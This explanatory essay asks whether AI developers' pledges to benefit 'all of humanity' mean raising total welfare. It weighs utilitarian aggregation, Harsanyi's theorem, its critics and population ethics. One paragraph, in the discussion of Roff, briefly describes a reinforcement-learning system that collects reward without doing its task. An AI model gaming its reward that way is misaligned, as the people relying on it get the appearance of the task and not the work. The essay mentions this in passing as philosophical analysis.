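# Does benefiting "all of humanity" mean raising total human welfare?

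## What the developers promise and two ways to read it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence often say their purpose is to benefit humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to ensure that the technology benefits "all of humanity". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describe their purposes in nearly the same words. A new technology can leave most people better off and some worse off, and this wording doesn't make clear whether a company whose technology does that has kept its promise.

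Economists and moral philosophers have a standard way to make this kind of talk precise. They treat how well each person's life goes as a quantity, add up the quantities, and ask whether the total has risen. Someone who takes the word "all" literally may instead want a test that applies to each person separately. Either test can make the promise definite, but the promise means something different under each.

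### The purposes now in force

In its 2018 Charter, a short public statement of principles, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", the company also promises to use whatever influence it gains over how AGI is deployed to ensure that the technology is "used for the benefit of all", and not to enable uses that harm humanity or put too much power in a few hands. OpenAI has revised its principles, but Euronews (2026) compared the 2018 text with the April 2026 version and found "benefits all of humanity" in both.

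A charter of this sort is a voluntary declaration, but the mission also appears in a document with legal force. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure* the two have the same mission. Delaware created this type of company in 2013. Its directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The purpose goes into the certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state. OpenAI Group's certificate repeats the mission and adds, as quoted in CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, that the work includes conducting or funding AI research.

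The certificate goes further on safety and security. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) describes a provision that requires the board to consider only the mission on these issues, and not the stockholders' financial interests. The meaning of "benefits all of humanity" matters most here, because the directors have nothing else to go by. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the official statement carried in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

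Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its certificate, in the May 2026 version that CNA quotes, commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The first certificate, from 2021, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, committed it to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The older phrase treats humanity more as a single thing, since a civilisation's culture and technology can improve while some of its members do badly. The newer phrase more naturally refers to people's good, though it still does not mention each person.

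Anthropic stated the same purpose in the October 2026 prospectus for its planned stock market listing. The prospectus makes "Company Purpose" a defined term, which the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 times in 318 pages. A prospectus is meant to warn investors as well as attract them, and Anthropic says in this one that it cannot assure them it will achieve the purpose.

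Google DeepMind's version is the shortest: "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." It appears on the laboratory's website, for instance on the page for *Finding humour in AI*. A sentence on a website does not bind directors the way a Delaware certificate of incorporation does. On another page, Google DeepMind says it works to ensure that AI "benefits everyone" and hopes for technologies that could "improve billions of people's lives". Those are quite different ambitions, because some eight billion people are alive, and a technology could improve billions of lives while leaving billions of other people no better off, or worse off.

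None of these purpose clauses defines benefit, and the law does little to supply a definition. CNA explains that a public benefit corporation must develop standards for meeting its mission and report on its progress at least every two years, but no independent auditor has to check the result. Experts consulted for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged OpenAI to use its new corporate charter to spell out what it means for AGI to benefit all of humanity, but the mission clause OpenAI filed does not do so. If a company fails to deliver its stated benefit, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of its stock, or $2 million worth, can sue the board over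 it. People harmed by the technology cannot bring such a suit unless they own that much stock.

### Welfare, and how to count it across people

From here on, "welfare" means how well a person's life goes for that person. It differs from income, because someone can earn less and live better, or keep a salary and lose their health. It also differs from power or choice, the terms OpenAI has lately used for its aims. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, states the company's core belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment". More options usually help a person, but someone can gain options and still have a worse life. Reading the developers' pledges as pledges about welfare is therefore an interpretation, though a natural one, because in ordinary speech to benefit somebody is to make their life go better.

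Suppose each person's welfare can be expressed as a number. If n people have welfare levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, total welfare is the sum w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, and average welfare is that sum divided by n. As long as the number of people stays fixed, the two rise and fall together. The share of people who gain is the number whose welfare is higher than it would otherwise have been, divided by n. This share does not depend on how much anyone gains or loses. If ninety people out of a hundred gain one unit each and the other ten lose twenty each, ninety per cent have gained but total welfare has fallen by 110.

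Adding up welfare assumes that a unit of it is the same size in every life. Otherwise, it would make no sense to weigh one person's gain of 10 against another's loss of 20. Checking people one at a time requires knowing only whether each person's own life goes better.

### The two readings

On the aggregate reading, a developer keeps its pledge to benefit humanity if the sum or average of people's welfare goes up. The pledge is about the whole, much as "the economy grew" is, so it can be kept even if some people become worse off. On the each-person reading, a developer keeps a pledge to benefit all of humanity only if every person gains. Someone whose life goes exactly as well as before has not benefited, so the pledge is broken if even one person is no better off.

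The aggregate reading comes in two strengths, and people often slide from one to the other. The weaker version asks only that the total rise. The stronger version asks that the developer make the total as high as possible, which means comparing what it did with everything else that it could have done. A company could pass the first test easily and fail the second badly, by releasing a technology that did some good when a different release would have done far more. (The reverse can happen too. If every way of building the technology would lower the total, the best a developer can do is build nothing, and then the total is as high as it can be without having risen.)

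The certificates and mission statements call for a benefit but do not use "maximise" or any similar word. The word does appear in less formal documents. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* includes among the company's values a commitment to decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". This is close to the stronger aggregate reading, although "positive outcomes" need not mean a sum of welfare.

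OpenAI's statements support both readings, sometimes within a page. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that decisions made now can help "maximize the good" and that AI will be "hugely beneficial on the whole". Both phrases fit the goal of raising total welfare. He also wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", which is about every person, although it describes an opportunity that some people may miss. In another passage he expects that "most people" could live more meaningful lives than most can today, which is a claim about the share who gain. It would be unfair to hold an essay of this kind to the standards of a contract, but it doesn't settle which promise OpenAI has made.

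### One hundred people

A hypothetical case shows the difference precisely. One hundred people each have welfare 50, and a new technology raises ninety of them to 60 and lowers the other ten to 30.

| Group | Welfare of each, without the technology | Welfare of each, with it | Group's sum without it | Group's sum with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people who gain | 50 | 60 | 4,500 | 5,400 |
| 10 people who lose | 50 | 30 | 500 | 300 |
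| All 100 (average, then total) | 50 | 57 | 5,000 | 5,700 |

Ninety of the 100 people gain 10 units each, and the other ten lose 20 each. The gains add up to 900 and the losses to 200, so the total rises from 5,000 to 5,700 and the average from 50 to 57.

The developer has comfortably kept its pledge on the aggregate reading but has broken it ten times on the each-person reading. People can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the developer kept its pledge.

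If the technology instead took the ten people down to zero, the total would still be 5,400, and the pledge would still be kept under the weaker aggregate reading. If ninety-nine people rose to 90 and one slipped from 50 to 49, the total would nearly double, but the pledge would be broken under the each-person reading. Most people will find at least one of these results hard to accept.

The example is not a forecast, but the developers recognise that AI could have this kind of result. Altman says that AI will be beneficial on the whole, then accepts a responsibility to minimise harm, including "local harms". The table shows the same combination of a net gain and local harms, and a commitment to minimise harm still allows some. Anthropic, explaining why it wanted an unusual form of corporate governance, lists "large-scale economic disruption" among the harms that AI could impose on people who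 have no contract with the company and so no way to charge for what they suffer.

The developer might also have a second option, a more cautious release that would bring each of the hundred people to 55, for a total of 5,500. This release satisfies the each-person reading, and it satisfies the weaker aggregate reading because 5,500 is more than 5,000. It fails the stronger aggregate reading because the first release would bring the total to 5,700. A developer that had promised to make total welfare as high as possible would have to choose the first release, even though it drops ten people to 30. The weaker aggregate reading permits either release.

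### What a higher total does and does not show

If every person gains, total welfare must rise, because the change in the total is the sum of everyone's gains. But total welfare can also rise when some people lose. In the table, the total rose by 700 even though ten people lost.

So if total or average welfare has not risen, somebody has not gained, and the claim that everyone has gained is false. But a rise in either figure, however large, does not establish the claim, because neither figure shows how the gains and losses were distributed. And if every person does gain, the total must be higher, but it need not be as high as possible, as the release that brings everybody to 55 shows.

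### Better off than what?

Both readings need a point of comparison, because a gain is always relative to something. Altman ends by committing OpenAI to do its part "to make the future better than the past". Comparing before with after is easiest, but it is misleading because it ignores what would have happened without the technology. If illness would have lowered a patient's welfare from 50 to 30 and an AI-designed drug holds it at 45, she is worse off than last year, but the drug has helped her a great deal. A worker whose welfare rises from 50 to 55, when it would have reached 65 without the technology, is better off than last year but worse off than he would have been.

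From here on, this report therefore compares how people fare with how they would have fared without the technology. In the example, 50 is the level without the technology, not the level the day before. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the ten, so it must be estimated, and a developer and its critics may estimate it differently.

A world without the technology is also different from a world without OpenAI. If OpenAI had never existed, another firm might have built much the same systems, so OpenAI's own effect on anyone's welfare could be small. Its Charter supports the comparison with a world without the technology, because under it OpenAI will count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others bring about the outcome. The pledge therefore concerns how AGI affects people, whoever builds it.

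The comparison is harder over the "long term" that Anthropic mentions, because over a century or two a powerful technology will affect who is born. Someone who exists only because of the technology has no level of welfare in the history without it to compare with. The example leaves this problem out because the same hundred people exist in both histories.

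## The case for adding up everyone's welfare

People who favour adding up welfare take "all" in a pledge to benefit "all of humanity" to specify whose welfare goes into the sum. This is their long-standing answer to the objection that a total can rise while some people lose. On their view, a developer that counted only its customers, or only Americans, would have measured the wrong thing, however large the gain it found.

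### Who goes into the sum

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham was an early advocate of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves quotes his instructions for judging an act, which are to add up the good it does to each person it helps and the harm it does to each person it hurts, and then "Take the balance." This method counts the people who lose, since their losses reduce the balance.

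John Stuart Mill, Jeremy Bentham's most famous follower, credited him with the rule "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mill thought the greatest happiness principle had no meaning unless one person's happiness counted for exactly as much as the same amount of another's. His contemporary Herbert Spencer objected that this view assumes a prior principle, that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill answered that it assumes only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them, so that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does to any other quantity.

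Mill's rule gives each person a place in the calculation. According to *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009), commentators usually read it as a reminder to lawmakers to consider everyone's interests, not as a right against being sacrificed, since the utilitarian principle lets larger interests override smaller ones. A utilitarian would say that the calculation treated the ten people who lost in the example of the hundred fairly, because each unit they lost counted for as much as each unit somebody else gained, but the ten might reply that fair treatment requires more than counting their losses equally.

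In *The Methods of Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) asks "who the 'all' are" whose happiness we should take into account, and answers that they are all the beings who can feel pleasure and pain. A pledge to benefit humanity covers fewer beings, since it leaves out animals, but the same impartiality applies among humans. Sidgwick argues that if my own happiness is desirable, then "the equal happiness of any other person must be equally desirable". A developer that agreed with him could not give extra weight to the happiness of its shareholders or the citizens of its own country.

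This is an attractive way to understand "all", but it doesn't yet explain why we should add up people's welfare. A rule that judged every outcome by the welfare of the worst-off person would also be impartial, because it wouldn't matter who that person was. Greaves notes that Bentham gives no justification for summing in particular, and that Mill doesn't even say explicitly that he is summing.

### Harsanyi's theorem

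The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in 1955. He begins his paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by acknowledging that the old idea of social welfare as a sum had not withstood criticism. Another economist, Abram Bergson, had suggested replacing the sum with a function of any form, which each person could choose according to their own values. Harsanyi showed that anyone who accepts some modest-looking conditions about risk has much less choice than that.

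The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, like a lottery ticket. In Greaves's statement of it, there are three conditions:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects from better to worse for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of prospects, from better to worse for society, obeys the same axioms.
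3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

The axioms of expected utility theory are consistency rules for ranking prospects. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects and must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. And if A is better than B, replacing B with A inside a larger gamble must improve the gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a ranking follows these rules, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the better of two prospects always has the higher average utility, weighted by probability. To find one person's utilities, we can set her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 100. If another outcome is exactly as good for her as a 70 per cent chance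 of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 70.

The third condition, which economists call the Pareto condition, requires society to follow its members' preferences whenever they are unanimous. It does not cover cases where they disagree.

From these conditions Harsanyi derived that the overall value of an outcome is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is a fixed positive weight for that person, and so on for everyone else in the group. The conditions include nothing about adding people's utilities together. An example with two people, Ann and Ben, and three possible outcomes shows where the addition comes from.

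| Outcome | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does well | 80 | 20 |
| Ben does well | 20 | 80 |
| They share | 50 | 50 |

A coin toss between the top two outcomes gives Ann and Ben an average utility of 50 each. The toss and sharing are therefore equally good for each of them, so by the third condition they are equally good overall. By the second condition, the overall value of the toss is halfway between the values of its two outcomes. The value of sharing must therefore also be halfway between the values of the two unequal outcomes, with no bonus for equality.

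Suppose someone gave equality a bonus by multiplying the two utilities. Each unequal outcome would score 1,600 and sharing would score 2,500, so this person would have to rank sharing above the coin toss, even though neither Ann nor Ben has any reason to prefer it. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, so an extra unit of utility for Ann must add the same amount to overall value wherever she starts and however Ben is doing. This means that overall value must be a sum of utilities with a fixed weight for each person.

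Harsanyi's result supports the aggregate reading much better than Bentham's argument did. Releasing a powerful AI system is a gamble, and the developer would presumably like to be consistent about risk. It would also not want to choose an option that is worse for everybody. A developer that meets both conditions will rank its options as though it were adding up utilities, so a critic who rejects the sum must say which condition to give up.

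Nobody meets such conditions perfectly, but the conclusion still roughly holds when the departures are small. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a decision maker violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its ranking must be close to some utilitarian sum. So a developer that almost always follows unanimous interests must come close to adding up everyone's welfare.

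Disagreement about the facts is a more serious difficulty. Suppose Ann supports a release because she expects to gain at Ben's expense, and Ben supports it because he expects to gain at Ann's. They are unanimous, but at least one of them is wrong, and it isn't clear that anyone should defer to their agreement. The version above avoids this problem by using the same probabilities for everybody's prospects, but people have not agreed on probabilities for what advanced AI will do.

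### From some weights to equal weights

Harsanyi's formula gives each person a fixed weight, which stays the same however well or badly that person is doing. Nothing so far prevents Ann's weight from being a thousand times Ben's. This is a big gap in the argument, because with the right weights a sum can favour almost anybody. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which gives its own proof of the theorem, points out that if people's preferences differ enough, every consistent ranking of the options matches some linear combination of their utilities. Some of those combinations need negative weights, which Harsanyi's third condition forbids, but the condition allows any positive weights.

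Equal weights require two further steps. The first is a common scale for comparing people's welfare, which any sum of welfare assumes. Harsanyi's utilities don't provide one, because Ann's 100 is only the top of her own range. We could multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten without changing any ranking, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning without a common scale.

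The other step is anonymity, the rule that shuffling welfare levels among people doesn't change how an outcome ranks. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds it to the theorem as a separate condition. On a common scale, anonymity implies equal weights. If Ann at 60 and Ben at 50 is exactly as good as Ann at 50 and Ben at 60, then ten units for Ann are worth the same as ten for Ben.

Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on most points, accepts that his original conditions lead only to a sum with possibly unequal weights. Harsanyi himself thought he needed no extra moral postulate to make the weights equal because, as *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains, a rational person with an equal chance of being anybody would weight everyone equally. A developer that has promised to benefit all of humanity should find it easy to accept anonymity, the condition that it doesn't matter who has which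 level of welfare. Anonymity expresses Mill's "everybody to count for one" mathematically, and is a natural reading of "all". A common scale for comparing different people's welfare is harder to establish, and the promise doesn't provide one.

### The coin toss and the meaning of the numbers

The economist Peter Diamond criticized Harsanyi's second condition in 1967. A hospital has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients, Ann and Ben. It can give the dose to Ann, give it to Ben, or toss a coin. If their welfare counts equally, treating Ann is just as good as treating Ben. The axioms of expected utility theory imply that a toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. Yet many people feel the toss is better, since it gives both patients a chance. If they are right, the axioms may be wrong for society even if they suit a single person's interests.

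The usual reply is that the example leaves out part of the outcomes. Perhaps it is worse for Ben to go without the drug because the hospital simply picked Ann than to go without it after losing a fair toss. Suppose the dose is worth 40 units to whoever gets it, and being passed over without a chance lowers Ben's welfare by 5. Then treating Ann outright adds 35 to the total and tossing the coin adds 40, so the toss is better by total welfare and the example is consistent with the theorem. This reply works if unfair treatment makes a person's life go worse. It doesn't help someone who thinks unfairness is bad even when it makes nobody's life worse, because a sum of welfare can't include that kind of badness. A more hard-line defender would deny that the toss has any value in itself and say that we like lotteries because they stop hospitals from favouring their friends.

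The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a different complaint. They allowed that Harsanyi had derived a sum, but doubted that it was a sum of welfare. Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of gambles, and it is not obvious that a number obtained that way measures how well a life is going. Suppose Ann could end up with welfare of 0, 25 or 100, and that a certain 25 is exactly as good a prospect for her as a coin toss between 0 and 100. On the utility scale, the middle outcome must then sit halfway, at 50, though in welfare it is only a quarter of the way up. Suppose the same is true of Ben, and compare two outcomes:

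| Outcome | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben both have welfare of 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Ann has welfare of 100, Ben has 0 | 100 | 100 |

Harsanyi's formula ranks these two outcomes as equally good, while Bentham would choose the second. Someone who cares especially about the worse off could accept every step of Harsanyi's proof and still reject adding up welfare.

In the exchange that Greaves reproduces, Harsanyi dismisses Sen's proposal as a "camouflage operation". He thought that if we agree to choose policies by adding up these utilities, we gain nothing by refusing to call them welfare. Sen insisted that his own welfare numbers were meaningful and reflected his judgement of how large the gaps in welfare between lives are.

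Greaves thinks Harsanyi's puzzlement was reasonable. She compares welfare to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but whether one is "twice as big" as the other has no answer until we specify side length, face area or volume. She tentatively suggests that talk of welfare was in the same state before decision theory. People could often tell which of two lives went better, but "four times as good" had no settled meaning. If so, there was no existing fact about the scale for Harsanyi to get wrong, and he made the question precise by choosing a scale that fitted what people already meant.

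That is a reasonable defence of Harsanyi, but it has an awkward consequence for a pledge to raise total welfare. Suppose a technology moves Ann and Ben from 25 each to 100 and 0. The total doubles on one scale and stays the same on the other. If both scales are legitimate, whether the developer has kept its pledge depends on which one we choose. The difficulty disappears when everybody gains, because the total then rises on every scale, but the two readings lead to the same conclusion in that case anyway.

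### When every loss is a veto

Many people who favour the aggregate reading don't rely on a theorem; they can't see how an organisation that affects billions of people could work any other way. Suppose a developer releases a system so safe that each person on Earth has only a one-in-a-million chance of ending up worse off because of it. With eight billion people, about 8,000 will end up worse off. If harm to any one person is enough to rule out an action, the developer may not release the system. Under the same rule, a government couldn't build a new road or approve a vaccine with rare side effects.

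If the developer keeps the system in the laboratory, a promise to benefit every person also goes unfulfilled, because nobody is better off than they would have been without the system. When one interpretation makes a promise impossible to keep and another makes it demanding but possible, it is charitable to choose the second.

Even something given away for free will miss some people. Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, considered this problem in *AI Benefits Post 4* (2020), part of a series on how AI companies could share what they create. If a company uses AI to design a vaccine and publishes the formula, people who would never have caught the disease gain little or nothing. A free web service helps some people far more than others, and a government can block it. Help that suits each country's needs can reach people better, but reaching every member of every population takes a great deal of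 work. O'Keefe advised benefactors committed to universality and equality to put small pools of resources into goods that people almost anywhere can use. Such goods would not be truly universal, but they would come closer than dividing a small pool among all the world's countries.

I don't think anyone should dismiss the practical argument, but its conclusion is narrower than people sometimes suppose.

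Almost anything a developer does will leave some people slightly worse off, so benefiting all of humanity can't mean giving each person a veto. That rules out the veto, but it doesn't by itself show that the goal should be to raise total welfare. A developer could accept small losses to some people and still refuse to ruin one person's life to give millions of others a small convenience.

### Putting welfare first, from inside OpenAI

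O'Keefe's five posts, published on his own blog between 22 June and 21 July 2020, contain the clearest statement of the aggregate reading from inside a developer. *AI Benefits Post 2* lists objectives for a plan to share AI's benefits, of which the "foremost is simply maximizing wellbeing." The secondary goals include equality, respect for people's autonomy, democratic decision-making, and modesty about predicting effects on something as complicated as the world economy.

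O'Keefe ranked equality second, but he argued that pursuing the primary goal would already achieve much of what equality aims for. Since "the rate of improvements to wellbeing probably decreases with income", anyone trying to maximise wellbeing has to consider who gets the money. He gave no formula, but economists commonly assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Here is how a gift of $1,000 affects welfare on that assumption.

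| Yearly income before the gift | Income after it | Gain in welfare (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 0.693 |
| $10,000 | $11,000 | 0.095 |
| $100,000 | $101,000 | 0.010 |

The poorest person gains about 70 times as much as the richest. Giving the person on $100,000 an equal gain would take another $100,000. So even a company that didn't value equality for its own sake would start with the poor if it had a fixed sum to give away.

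The calculation assumes that everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, but someone with heavy medical costs, for instance, gets less. It also applies most directly to gifts, and most of AI's effects on incomes will not be gifts. On the logarithmic assumption, halving an income lowers welfare by exactly as much as doubling one raises it. If a technology doubles the incomes of two people on $100,000 and halves the income of one person on $1,000, total welfare rises. Because returns to income fall, losing a given amount of money reduces a poor person's welfare more than a rich person's, but total welfare can still rise when poor people lose income.

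When a commenter suggested that equality was at best a consequence of the curve, O'Keefe replied that he wasn't sure this was the best justification, and offered others. He noted that many AI organisations had endorsed the Asilomar Principles, guidelines under which AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and said they should follow through if they wanted people's trust. He added that people value equality psychologically, and that giving something to rich countries too might be prudent for global stability.

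In the same discussion he said that he liked the idea of maximising quality-adjusted life years, a measure from health economics that counts years of life, adjusted for health. But he thought it "suboptimal" for a very powerful AI company to impose that goal on the world by itself. Someone can believe that a higher total is better and still not want a private company to decide for everyone to pursue it.

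The final post, *AI Benefits Post 5*, contains the same tension. It proposes that a group in charge of distributing benefits should generally have the job of maximising them, but also describes the work as "egalitarian and universal". O'Keefe acknowledged that he had not come close to solving how to balance several objectives.

### Whether "beneficial" already means the greatest good

This argument would be unnecessary if "beneficial" already meant raising total welfare. The policy researcher Heather Roff (2020) claims something close to that in *Expected Utilitarianism*. She argues that anyone who believes a beneficial AI is an ethical AI is committed to treating benefit as the greatest good for the greatest number. She meant this as a warning, because she thought AI researchers had taken on a moral theory without noticing, along with the problems that philosophers have found in it over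 three centuries.

Roff bases part of her case on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. She compares such a system to a utilitarian who follows pleasure and avoids pain. Both choose the actions they expect to produce the most of some future good. She also sees the same failures in both. A system that finds a way to collect reward without doing its task resembles a pleasure-seeker who plugs himself into a machine that produces pleasant experiences.

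The parallel with reinforcement learning doesn't justify adding up welfare across people. A reinforcement learner adds up its own rewards over time, whereas a utilitarian adds up welfare across people. The designer chooses what the reward measures. It could be total welfare, but it could equally be the welfare of the worst-off person, or minus one for every human being the system leaves worse off. A system with that last reward would maximise its total reward by avoiding the very losses that the aggregate reading permits.

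The argument from the word "beneficial" has a similar gap. Calling something beneficial means that it does good, so consequences matter. But this does not show that nothing else matters, or that one person's benefit can make up for another's loss. For example, a will can benefit all of a man's children by leaving something to each of them.

The slogan "the greatest good for the greatest number" is ambiguous, because the option that produces the most good may not be the one that helps the most people. In the example of the hundred people, the bolder release produced the higher total but the cautious one helped more people, so a developer could not use the slogan to choose between them. Roff herself discusses ways to avoid simple maximisation, including constraints on what a system may do, a separate value such as fairness to settle conflicts, and a point at which the system has had enough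 reward.

Roff's claim is more plausible as a description of a habit of thought. People who spend their careers maximising functions may well slide from "beneficial" to "as much benefit as possible" without asking how the benefits should be distributed. But no major AI developer has formally adopted a sum of welfare as the meaning of its mission. O'Keefe's posts were personal writing, not company policy. OpenAI (2016) described its mission as ensuring that AI's benefits are "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", which is a goal about distribution. In the current principles, Altman follows the promise to benefit all of humanity with commitments to democratise AI and to empower everyone to achieve their own goals, and he gives no rule for adding one person's gains to another's losses.

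## Total, average and weighted sums

Cullen O'Keefe's posts made "maximizing wellbeing" the main goal without settling whether a company should maximise the total or the average. The choice makes no difference when the number of people is fixed, because the outcome with the higher total also has the higher average. In the example of the hundred people, the bold release has a higher total and a higher average than the cautious one.

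Total and average welfare can also be compared between outcomes in which different people exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* discusses two cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One woman can take a treatment that will give her child a better life. Another can postpone her pregnancy and have a different child, whose life will be better than that of the child she would have had now. Parfit thought that the change in who is born makes no moral difference, so the reason to wait is as strong as the reason to take the treatment. Total and average welfare both fit his view, because they depend only on how many people there are and how well off they are. The each-person reading does not fit it, because waiting makes no particular child better off.

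### When the number of people changes

A technology can also change how many people ever live, for instance by curing infertility or changing how many children people want. Total and average welfare can then move in opposite directions. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, compare a world of 100 people at welfare 10 with a world of 200 people at welfare 5. Each world has a total welfare of 1,000, so they are equally good on the total view, although the average in the larger world is half as high. If the larger world had one more person at welfare 5, its total would be higher.

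In other cases the average rises while the total falls. If the ten people whom the bold release leaves at 30 had never been born, the average would be 60 instead of 57, and the total would be 5,400 instead of 5,700. The average would be higher only because the people below it were missing, and nobody's life would go better.

Dying differs from never being born because someone who dies young has still had a life. An average taken over whole lives includes that life, at whatever level of welfare it reached, but a survey of people now alive leaves it out. If a technology killed the ten people with a welfare level of 30, the average in next year's survey would be 60, and a company that relied on the survey would wrongly conclude that things had improved.

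The total view also requires a zero point, a level at which a life is neither worth living nor worse than nothing. The choice of zero doesn't affect comparisons between outcomes with the same number of people, because adding 10 to everybody's score raises every total by the same amount, but it can when the number of people differs. For example, 100 people at 10 have a total of 1,000, which is higher than the 800 for 200 people at 4. Adding 10 to every score gives the larger group the higher total, 2,800 to 2,000. A developer that wanted to raise total welfare over several generations would therefore have to decide at what level a life becomes worth living, and the mission statements give no guidance on this.

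### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit called one consequence of the total view the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population, however large and however good its members' lives, some much larger population would be better, even though everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Ten billion people at a welfare level of 80 have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people at a level of 1 have a total of 1,000 billion, so on the total view the larger population is better. Parfit (2016) compares the happiness in such a world to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that hold one drop each.

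People who accept the total view have several replies. Chappell and colleagues point out that people are bad at imagining very large numbers, and that "barely worth living" makes us think of a bad life, although such a life is good by definition. They add that the total view need not favour a huge population in practice, because crowding may lower everyone's quality of life so much that adding people reduces total welfare.

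A more troubling reply is that we can reach the same conclusion without assuming the total view. If there are 100 people at 80 and we add 100 others at 70 without affecting the first group, it is hard to see how this makes things worse, since nobody loses and the new people have very good lives. The average is now 75. If all 200 people were at 76 instead, the total and the average would both be higher and there would be no inequality, so this seems better. But then 200 people at 76 are better than 100 people at 80, and by repeating these steps we can get down to an enormous population at 1.

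Philosophers disagree about which step to reject, if any. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, Gustafsson, Greaves and colleagues (2021) agree that implying the conclusion is not enough to rule a theory out, even though some of them accept the conclusion and others doubt that it makes sense.

The average view avoids the conclusion, since adding people at 1 can never make up for a fall in the average, but it has worse problems. Suppose the only person in existence is in agony. Chappell and colleagues explain that, on the average view, we could improve this world by creating a million more people in very slightly milder agony. The view also ranks a world with one extremely happy person above a world of ten billion people who are almost as happy. This is a serious problem for a pledge to benefit humanity in the long term, because average human welfare over all of history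 might be highest if the species died out after an unusually good century.

Some philosophers try to avoid both sets of problems by counting only the welfare above a critical level. With N people at an average of Q and a critical level of c, the value of an outcome is N × (Q − c). If c is 5, adding a trillion people at 1 makes the world worse, so the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows. But adding 1,000 people at 1 changes the value by −4,000, while adding 100 people at −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, changes it by −1,500. By this measure, it would be better to create the 100 miserable people than the 1,000 whose lives are worth living. Several theorems show that every theory of this kind conflicts with at least one claim that most people find obvious, so a developer can't escape the difficulty by choosing a different formula.

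### When the average rises and most people lose

Even when the population is fixed, average welfare can rise while most people become worse off. Suppose five people have welfare of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a new technology lowers the first four by 2 and raises the fifth to 108. The average rises from 30 to 40.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
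| Without the technology | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| With it | 8 | 18 | 28 | 38 | 108 | 40 | 28 |

The mean, which is the usual sense of "average", rises by a third. But the median, the welfare of the person in the middle, falls, and four out of five people are worse off. A developer that measured success by mean welfare would count this as a large improvement.

Measuring the median instead would catch this case but miss others. The bold release raises the median of the hundred people from 50 to 60, and the median would still be 60 if the ten who lose fell to zero. The median can even rise when most people lose. If three people are at 10, 20 and 30, and the poorest rises to 40 while the other two each fall by one, the median rises from 20 to 29 because the person who started at 30 is now in the middle. Two of the three are worse off.

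### Whose welfare goes in

Classical utilitarians such as Sidgwick count every being that can feel pleasure or pain, while the developers' missions mention only humanity. Until recently, this difference mattered mainly for animals, but it could matter much more if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more welfare from people's sacrifices than those people lose. Anyone who aimed only to maximise total welfare would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious software could be such a creature. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary", defined as a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources.

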